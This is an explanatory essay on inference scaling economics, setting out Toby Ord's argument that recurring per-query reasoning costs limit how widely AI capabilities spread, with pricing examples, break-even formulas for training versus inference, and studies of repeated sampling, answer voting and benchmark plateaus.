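# Recurring per-query costs as a limit on inference scaling

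## Paying once for training or every time for use: the argument in outline

Inference scaling means getting better results from a finished AI model by letting it compute for longer on each request. The older approach is to train the model more. A developer pays for training once, before anyone uses the model, while the cost of longer computation recurs with every use. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has argued since early 2025 that this difference sets an economic limit on inference scaling. If he is right, a model can solve a hard problem in a test and still be too expensive to use on most problems of that kind.

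### Training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and turn down harmful requests. They also increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts the weights according to whether it succeeded. The computation used in both stages is called training compute.

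Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the company deploys the model. Running the model on a request is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute. The model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece takes another pass through the weights, so an output ten times as long takes roughly ten times the computation.

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared the model to an employee. Pre-training is like sending the employee through school, university and perhaps graduate school, and inference is like the time they get for a particular job. Someone who has to dictate a client's report in ten minutes will do worse than the same person with a hundred or a thousand minutes to draft, criticise and rearrange it, though the client sees only the final version either way. The comparison also applies to cost, since the education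 serves every later job but the hours spent on a report are billed to one client.

### Tokens and the bill

Companies measure and sell inference in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and the amount of text it holds varies between models. MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* estimates that a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on older Claude models and about 555,000 on newer ones. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

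The customer pays one rate for input, meaning the question and whatever documents come with it, and a higher rate for output. There is also a steep discount for cached input, which is text that the company has recently processed and kept in store. OpenAI, in its price list for enterprise customers, adds up the charge for a request like this:

cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

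The rates are in dollars per million tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on their current top models, so the bill tends to depend mostly on the length of the output.

### Reasoning models and the effort setting

Before the autumn of 2024, the output that customers paid for was, for most requests, just the answer. That changed on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model has learned through RL to write out a long line of thought before it answers, in which it tries an approach, checks it, drops it and tries another. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison called these "reasoning tokens" the most interesting new detail in the documentation. Developers who used o1 could not see the reasoning tokens but paid for them as output, and OpenAI suggested leaving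 room for around 25,000.

OpenAI's announcement also included a chart, which Ord refers to repeatedly, showing that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose both with more RL training and with more computation on each question. Developers thus had a second way to raise performance. Two months later, the press reported that OpenAI was gaining less than it had hoped from ever larger pre-training runs.

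Model providers now routinely charge for hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a request, depending on the problem's difficulty. The consultancy IntuitionLabs compared four large providers in September 2026 and found that all of them charge for reasoning at the output rate.

Users have some control over how much reasoning they buy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort settings for that model, from "low" to "max". A higher setting does not change the price per token, but it can make the model use more tokens, which raises the total cost. Some models do not let users turn reasoning off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes for developers moving from older models.

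### One question at two prices

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Exame, *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol*, 2026). Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2. Suppose a user sends GPT-6.2 Astra a 2,500-token web page with a question about it and gets a 300-token answer, around 200 words. The model might use 300 tokens on reasoning for an easy question at low effort and 30,000 for a hard one at a high setting. Both reasoning counts are assumptions within the range that OpenAI gives for its reasoning models.

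| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 2,500 tokens at $8 per million | $0.020 | $0.020 |
| Reasoning, 300 or 30,000 tokens at $40 per million | $0.012 | $1.200 |
| Answer, 300 tokens at $40 per million | $0.012 | $0.012 |
| Total | $0.044 | $1.232 |

The user sees an answer of the same length in both cases but pays 28 times as much for the second. Reasoning effort can also affect the price more than the choice of model does. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, so the long-reasoning request would cost about $0.31 on Sol, which is still seven times the price of the quick answer from Astra.

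None of these sums is large, and longer work need not cost much either. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, including a small fee for running time. Ord worries about what happens when getting the next improvement means multiplying such figures by ten, and then by ten again.

### The argument

Ord made his case in several pieces during 2025. He published the essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February. In October he returned to its themes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and published two shorter pieces on where the gains of reasoning models come from. He published another piece in December, on the cost of AI agents. The outline below is a reconstruction of his argument from these pieces.

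1. A developer pays for training once and shares the cost among all later uses, while inference costs money on every use.
2. The returns to inference spending are logarithmic: each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the spending by the same factor.
3. Much of AI's recent progress depends on inference spending, and so will much of the progress to come.
4. The resulting costs stay high relative to what the work is worth.

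Therefore, capability gained in this way will be confined to valuable tasks and will spread slowly.

The first premise is about amortization, the spreading of a one-time cost over many uses. If a developer spends a hypothetical $100 million on training and the model then answers ten billion requests, each request carries one cent of the training cost, and with twice as many requests it would carry half a cent. Inference costs instead grow with the number of requests. A million requests like the cheap one in the table cost $44,000, and a million like the expensive one cost $1.23 million, however many customers share the service. As Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, these costs "can't be made up in volume". He adds that the largest AI companies had already begun to use more computation for serving customers than for training, so a tenfold or hundredfold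 rise in the cost of each answer affects the larger part of their spending. Extra training can also raise the cost of each use, because it usually goes with a larger model that costs more to run, so the number of uses needed for it to pay off has to be calculated.

The logarithmic relationship in the second premise means that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the amount of reasoning. Suppose that ten times as many reasoning tokens raise a model's score on some test from 40 to 55 per cent. The next 15 points then take a hundred times the original number, and the 15 after that a thousand times. If the reasoning behind the first score cost four cents, the cost rises to 40 cents, then $4, then $40, for the same gain at each step. Ord remarks that the industry generally counts this as good scaling behaviour. In a sense it is, since the gains continue for a good while, but steady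 progress on a chart can come with exponential growth in spending.

By themselves, these two premises would show only that inference scaling is expensive, and developers could avoid it if they had a cheaper option. The third premise rules out that option. Ord accepts that RL training makes reasoning models somewhat smarter, at a cost the developer pays once. But he holds that it mostly teaches them to make good use of a much longer line of thought, which has to be paid for every time the model is used. On future progress, Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL training gave cheap gains only because it started from a very small base, and that this advantage was nearly used up by late 2025. In his view, pre-training had already stalled, so inference scaling was the only form of scaling left.

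The fourth premise compares the cost with a value, for which Ord mostly uses the human wage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave a hypothetical example. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly a hundred times more training computation than the model before. If a model needed two more steps of that size to transform the economy, and developers got there by inference scaling, every use would cost 10,000 times as much as if they had got there by training. A system that would have done human-level work for a dollar an hour would instead cost $10,000 an hour, and hardly any employer would have a reason to switch. In December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, to estimate the hourly cost of agents (models that work through a task in many steps). He estimated that some agents,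 when working near the limit of their abilities, already cost about as much per hour of human-equivalent work as a software engineer.

In Ord's argument, capability stays confined to valuable tasks because a user can spend heavily on inference for one task and little on the rest. He gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simpler, more intuitive task. A buyer with a valuable enough problem can therefore have the best performance straight away, while everyone else makes do with less. The capability then spreads slowly because wider use depends on its price falling. Ord points out in the interview that such things have a long history of getting cheaper, and he does not say that a given capability will stay expensive forever. He claims that how fast the price falls would determine how fast the capability enters ordinary use, which formerly would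 have begun on the day the company released the model. If he is right, forecasts that infer economic effects directly from the best test results would predict those effects too early.

Ord's two main critics both replied in February 2026. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, accepts that the cost of each use can be significant at first, but expects the burden to be temporary because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that spending on inference is rising partly because models now take on larger tasks. Greenblatt argues that these tasks would also cost more to give to a person, so higher spending need not make AI more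 expensive relative to human labour.

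## When training more is cheaper than spending more on each query

Whether it pays to train a model further depends on how many queries the model will answer. If a developer spends F on training and the model answers N queries at a running cost of v each, then

average cost per query = F/N + v

As use grows, F/N shrinks and v stays where it is. Now suppose the developer can get the same improvement in two ways. It can spend an extra ΔF on training, which adds ΔF/N to the average cost, or it can let the existing model reason for longer, which adds Δv to every query. The costs are equal when ΔF/N = Δv, so the break-even volume is

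N* = ΔF/Δv

or the extra training cost divided by the saving per query. Above that volume, training is cheaper.

If the extra training costs $1 billion and the longer reasoning costs 9 cents per query, training more becomes cheaper after about 11 billion queries.

| Queries answered | Extra training, per query | Longer reasoning, per query | Longer reasoning, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $0.09 | $90,000 |
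| 1 billion | $1.00 | $0.09 | $90 million |
| 11.1 billion | $0.09 | $0.09 | $1 billion |
| 100 billion | $0.01 | $0.09 | $9 billion |

Spending $1 billion on training is not worthwhile if the model will serve only one million queries, because it would avoid just $90,000 in query costs. Over 100 billion queries, the same training would avoid $9 billion in query costs, for a net saving of $8 billion.

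A large service can reach such volumes quickly. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, OpenAI was producing around 100 million answers a day and would have passed 11 billion in under four months.

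However, only the queries that benefit from the improvement count towards the break-even volume. If one query in a hundred is hard enough to need longer reasoning, the developer can pay for it on those queries alone. The extra training would then pay off only after 1.1 trillion total queries, which would take thirty years at OpenAI's early 2024 rate. So inference scaling can make sense even for a company with very many users, if few of their questions are hard.

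The saving shrinks if the extra training also raises running costs. For example, if the better-trained model is larger and costs 4 cents more per query to run, the saving falls from 9 cents to 5 cents per query and the break-even volume rises to 20 billion queries.

Developers do not know the volume in advance, either. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the same break-even rule with output tokens in place of queries and extend it to uncertain demand. With fixed unit costs, the expected saving depends only on average demand, but the chance of saving anything depends on the whole distribution. In the $1 billion example, suppose the model has a one in ten chance of attracting 200 billion queries and otherwise attracts one billion. Average demand is 20.9 billion queries, well above break-even, and the expected saving is about $880 million. But nine times out of ten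 the developer ends up $910 million worse off, so a small company could reasonably decide against the training.

### How much inference does training replace?

To use the formula, a developer has to know how much extra training would save 9 cents per query. Some of the earliest careful measurements of this tradeoff come from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program could improve by training longer or by searching more possible continuations before each move. Jones found that a program trained ten times as much could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

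In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far a developer can trade training compute against inference compute with each of several techniques. They gave the ranges in powers of ten, which the table below converts into multiples.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× |
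| Searching ahead in a game | 40× | 40× |
| Removing weights that matter little (pruning) | 10× | 10× |
| Trying many times, with a cheap way to check answers | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Trying many times, with an expensive check | 10× | 28× |

The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute varies a good deal. When answers are easy to check, a developer can use a thousand times less training compute by having a weaker model make many attempts at each query, but inference then takes a million times more compute, or a hundredfold increase for each tenfold saving in training. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect a technique to save about a factor of ten in either training or inference compute in exchange for an increase of somewhat more than a factor of ten in the other.

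The example of $1 billion against 9 cents roughly follows this rule. A developer that has spent $110 million training a model that costs 1 cent per query to run can increase either training or inference spending tenfold. The extra training would cost about $1 billion, while the extra inference would add 9 cents to the cost of each query.

This evidence is incomplete because Villalobos and Atkinson had no figures for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that reasoning models depend on. Ord has since estimated a rate for RL, but the rule of thumb is still based on older methods.

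### How a developer should divide its compute

Ege Erdil, who wrote the Epoch AI article that cites Altman's figure, used the rule of thumb to argue that developers should spend comparable amounts of compute on training and inference. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in one can make up for a tenfold cut in the other, the developer can train with 10 units and serve the same users equally well with 10, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. A developer that spent 100 units on training and 1 on inference could save as much by cutting training to 10 and raising inference to 10.

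Erdil then allows for other exchange rates between training and inference. If β factors of ten in training compute, T, replace α factors of ten in inference compute, I, then a small step along the trade-off raises T in proportion to βT and lowers I in proportion to αI. At the split that minimizes total compute, these changes cancel, so βT = αI. Training should therefore get a share α/(α + β) of the compute, and inference the rest.

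For instance, suppose a tenfold increase in training can replace a hundredfold increase in inference, so that α is 2 and β is 1. A developer who divides 300 units equally between the two wastes some of them. Raising training from 150 units to 189 would let it cut inference from 150 to 95, reducing the total to about 283. Starting from 200 units of training and 100 of inference, the same proportional changes would raise the total to 315, so the developer does better to keep the 200/100 split. On Jones's rate for Hex, training would get 54 per cent of the total. One side should get ten times as much as the other only if α is ten times β or a tenth of it, and Erdil sees no support for that in the measured rates.

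By the same reasoning, a capability should become cheaper per query as demand for it grows, even without any new inventions. With a one-for-one exchange rate, training compute multiplied by compute per query stays constant at a given level of performance. If the number of queries grows a hundredfold, the cheapest response is to use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for each query. Total cost then rises tenfold, so the average cost per query falls to a tenth.

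This supports the first premise of Ord's argument, but it is also a problem for the argument. A company whose inference bill is far above its training bill has a reason to train more, which would bring the recurring cost down. Ord's argument requires that option to have run out. Erdil says the most plausible way for his own conclusion to fail is that developers use up all the known ways of saving inference through training and still find that inference dominates. Ord comes close to saying this has happened when he claims that pre-training has stalled. But Erdil was writing before the first reasoning models, and he also mentions that new ways of using training to save inference might turn up.

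His other, smaller caveats are that developers cannot foresee demand, that the speed at which chips move data may limit inference more than training, and that compute tends to get cheaper over time.

### Building a model for repeated attempts

With a given training budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. Model size is measured in parameters, also called weights. The widely used Chinchilla rule, named after the model DeepMind researchers used to demonstrate it in 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio gives the best predictions for the budget if running costs do not matter.

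In practice, developers often train their smaller models on far more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends, which is called overtraining. Zhao and Ren give the example of Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Suppose that a model with 16 billion parameters did equally well after training on only 4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and running a model takes about two per parameter for each token of output. The 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take 3.4 × 10²³ more operations to train, but 16 billion fewer for each token of output. The savings would equal the extra training computation after about 21 trillion tokens, or seven months of OpenAI's output at the rate Altman gave.

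That calculation assumes that the model answers each question once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* what size of model a developer should train if the model will try each question many times. A small model is weaker on each attempt but can make more attempts for the same money.

The researchers used 106 small models, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. Most came from an earlier study of the Chinchilla rule, and the researchers overtrained the other 21. On eight simple tasks, including elementary science questions and short arithmetic problems, they measured the probability p that each model assigned to the correct answer. They then calculated the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

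They fitted two laws to the results. One adds a term for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

error = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᶜ

P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the remaining letters are constants the researchers estimated from the models. Increasing P, D or k lowers the error, with diminishing returns.

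The other law predicts the success rate directly, so it has to account for differences in difficulty between questions. In a simple case from Zhao and Ren, a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. Two attempts at each question leave its success rate at 50 per cent, but a calculation from the average success rate would give 75 per cent. Roberts and colleagues therefore model the whole spread of success rates across questions.

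They then hold the inference budget for each question fixed, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. Under both laws, the best models are much smaller and more overtrained than under the Chinchilla rule. Among the models they trained, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks at the same training and inference budgets. On a task that asks for the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9 per cent of the time, against 27.3 per cent for one with 455 million. The small model got about 27 attempts within the budget and the larger one about two. The advantage survived further training on three of the tasks, although the best degree of overtraining fell somewhat.

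There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. On the elementary science questions, the better model scored 0.14 per cent and the other 0.07 per cent, so neither was useful before the further training. Every model had under a billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to training budgets about 400,000 times the largest tested. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which ignores the work of picking out the right answer. That takes little work for computer code with good tests, but much more for legal advice.

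Even so, the result weakens the idea that a developer first trains a model and then finds out what it costs to run. A developer that expects heavy inference can train for it and get better results from the same spending on each query. Roberts and colleagues leave the number of queries out of their calculation. Including a large number would favour small models even more, since every query would benefit.

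### Training costs come back too

One objection is that AI companies replace their models within months, so a training run has only a short time to earn back its cost.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. By 17 November, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the institute had tested Fable 5.2 on real work tasks, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its index of AI capabilities. Fable 5.1 was therefore Anthropic's newest Fable model for at most eleven weeks. A model has to answer about 30 million queries a day to reach 11 billion in a year, and 144 million a day to reach that total in eleven weeks.

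Eleven weeks probably understates how long spending on training stays useful. A new version isn't necessarily trained from scratch, and customers can keep using an old model after a better one comes out. But a developer today probably can't count on several years of use from a frontier model.

The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. Only about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development figure, went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and other development work. If F includes all of this, it is about ten times the cost of the final runs, and the company has to pay it again every year. The amount is also rising, and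 Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion.

These are rough numbers. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter. They leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.5 alone ranges from 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

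OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on inference as on its final training runs, but only about a third of what it spent on research and development as a whole. Erdil's prediction is loose enough to fit both ratios, since both are within a factor of ten.

Anthropic's figures are more recent and come from its IPO prospectus. The table gives the breakdown from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The split between free access and internal work is the site's own estimate.

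| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $2.49 on training, research and internal use for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. A year earlier, the figure was $1.18. Ord remarks that the largest AI companies already use more compute for serving customers than for training. That does not fit Anthropic, unless "training" means only the final runs. The comparison is imperfect because internal use includes Anthropic's staff running Claude, which is also inference.

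The objection is right that F is large, that it recurs and that N is smaller than it looks. This changes the numbers that go into the formula. Let F be everything a company spends on developing models in a year and N the number of queries they answer in that year. Doubling the number of queries still halves F/N but not v. Some of what F pays for also lasts beyond the year, since the lessons of an experiment carry over to later models. Other companies benefit as well. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

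Serving costs may not always grow with use. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold. Revenue is a poor measure of the number of queries, but the gap is partly explained by how Anthropic buys computing capacity. It orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it as it becomes available, however much customers use it. Tom's Hardware adds that demand exceeded capacity throughout, which held serving costs down. For a company in that position, an extra query in a given month may add almost nothing to the bill, though it takes up capacity that another customer or a training run could have used.

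When its capacity runs out, Anthropic has to buy more compute, and it usually pays more per unit to get it at short notice. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes this swing to buying short-term compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for training, research and serving, so customers' queries can't be blamed for the whole loss.

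Over a few months, training and per-query costs can both look fixed. But over a year or two, a company that expects ten times as many queries of the same kind has to order roughly ten times the capacity, unless it finds a cheaper way to answer them. It may well spend more on training too, as Anthropic did when its revenue grew, but answering the extra queries doesn't require it.

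## Why steady gains require multiplying costs

Ord's second premise concerns how a model's score rises with spending on inference. If the returns are logarithmic, then

score = a + b log₁₀ C

where C is the inference cost of a task, a is the score when C is one unit, and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in cost adds. Ord's rule of thumb implies that b is about 30. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* he observes that 100 times as much inference commonly takes a model from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent on a benchmark, or standard set of test problems. Two tenfold increases therefore add 60 points, and each ten points multiply the cost by the cube root of ten, about 2.15.

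| Score | Relative cost | Extra cost of the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | – |
| 30% | 2.15 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 46 | 25 |
| 80% | 100 | 54 |

Going from 70 to 80 per cent costs more than going from 20 to 70 per cent. A user who accepts 50 per cent pays a tenth of the price of 80 per cent.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI published a chart with o1 that plots scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against the computation used for RL training (left panel) and for each question (right panel). The scores climb in a nearly straight line in both panels, which looks like steady progress.

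The horizontal axis is logarithmic, however, so equal distances along it stand for equal multiples of compute. On a linear axis ten centimetres wide, the 20 per cent score in the table above would sit one millimetre from the left edge, 50 per cent at one centimetre, 70 per cent at 4.6 centimetres and 80 per cent at the right edge, so the line would rise steeply and then flatten out.

Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, contrasts the o1 chart with the chart of Moore's law, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. A straight line on the Moore's law chart represents exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, so progress looks smaller than it was. The o1 chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes progress look larger because a straight line there means that the cost grows exponentially.

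OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord reads each panel as covering a hundredfold increase in compute. That increase raises the score from about 20 to 80 per cent in the right panel, for inference, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent in the left, for RL training. RL training would therefore have to grow 10,000-fold to go from 20 to 80 per cent, though the developer would pay for it only once. Ord finds much the same slope for inference in Anthropic's first reasoning model and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He adds that some models stop improving below 80 per cent or improve more slowly.

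A straight line can't continue indefinitely because test scores can't exceed 100 per cent. Over a wide enough range of budgets, the points form an S-shaped curve, and the formula describes its middle.

### Where the pattern comes from

The simplest way to spend more on inference is to have a model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula that Roberts and colleagues used. A model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 90 per cent after 230.

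Another 230 attempts would bring the chance of success to 99 per cent, and 230 more would bring it to 99.9. On a single problem, then, the curve isn't logarithmic, and extra attempts are fairly efficient because a fixed number of them cuts the failure rate to a tenth each time.

The logarithm appears when a benchmark mixes problems whose difficulty differs by orders of magnitude. For example, a benchmark might have five equally large groups of problems. From the easiest group to the hardest, the model's chance of solving a problem per attempt is 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent.

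| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 93% |

In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points because it makes roughly one more group of problems solvable. The size of this gain depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty. Ord's 30 points per tenfold increase would correspond to problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over a little more than three orders of magnitude.

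Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation against data from 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Across all the problems, the average success rate followed a slower rule:

−log(average success rate) ≈ akᵇ, with b below zero

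They proved that, under mild conditions, this rule holds for large k only if the benchmark has the right kind of tail of very hard problems. If the model has a fair chance on every problem, the curve rises faster. Because the easier problems soon stop mattering, the 2025 paper *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* proposes using most of the sampling budget on the hardest ones. With many attempts, a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time is almost as informative to a forecaster as one it solves three quarters of the time.

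When nearly all problems are solved, the left side of the rule is almost equal to the share still unsolved. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that halving that share then requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. If b is −0.3, for example, each halving takes ten times as many attempts.

### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

The data came from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) established this pattern for language models. They gave two Llama 3 models 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: school arithmetic, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts at each problem in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real faults in software projects. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at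 least one attempt solved.

Coverage rose on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt. That is about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts, little more than half of Ord's rule of thumb. Many of the curves were close to straight lines on a logarithmic axis, although one for formal proofs fitted poorly. Repeated attempts also don't help a model that has no chance of solving a problem. Pythia, a family of older models, didn't solve a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

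Ord uses these results as a baseline in the Forethought essay. Exponentially rising cost is typical of brute force, and the o1 chart looks much like the charts for simple repetition. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, because otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop. The chart doesn't show how much better.

### Where the curves flatten

The models Brown and colleagues tested are weak by current standards and did not reason at length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more recent test, run mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute. It covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The models could revise their answers, and could summarise earlier work when they ran out of room.

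For five of the benchmarks, the paper reports the rise in average score from the usual token budget to its larger one. Dividing each rise by the number of tenfold increases in the budget gives a slope to compare with Ord's 30.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
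| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All five slopes are far below 30, partly because they describe only the upper end of each curve, after the usual budget has already produced the easier gains. The slopes are also rough. The FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems, the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models, and the TerminalBench figure extrapolates from less than a doubling. Still, Ord's rule clearly doesn't describe what a user gets by running a current benchmark well past its usual budget.

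On TerminalBench and a set of 71 cybersecurity puzzles, every model was still improving at the largest budget. On HealthBench, however, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and using 625 times as much computation barely improved their scores.

Other recent studies find the same mixture of steady gains and plateaus. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy climbs in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis before the gains slow, which happens early on easy mathematics and much later on hard competition problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models. The best achievable result kept rising with the budget, but no one way of using the extra compute was best in every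 case. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) defines a plateau as the largest budget at which an increase still brought a statistically significant gain, and places it at 112,000 tokens for one large open model on search tasks.

A plateau affects Ord's argument differently from a logarithmic curve. A logarithmic curve keeps rising, so users have a reason to pay for the next step, and costs can multiply. Once performance plateaus, more spending brings no improvement and a sensible user stops paying, so the model is limited by capability rather than cost.

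### When nobody can tell which answer is right

Coverage is useful only if someone can recognize a correct answer. A program can check each attempt at a formal proof, but no such program exists for most questions people ask, so the system has to choose one answer from among its attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts help much less when a single answer must be chosen from them. On competition mathematics, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the smaller Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. They then chose a single answer to each problem, either by taking the most common one or by having another model score the attempts. With the best method, the success rate rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent, although the user would pay a hundred times as much.

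Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of problems on which that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote over thousands of attempts will almost always be wrong. They analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88 per cent of the problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45 per cent by about 64 attempts.

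Using another model as a judge helps if the judge is good. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) use a mathematical model to show that more samples steadily reduce the error when the judge's preferences are close to the truth. When those preferences are far off, there is a best number of samples, beyond which the error can grow. Halder and Pehlevan also found such an optimum in tests with small language models.

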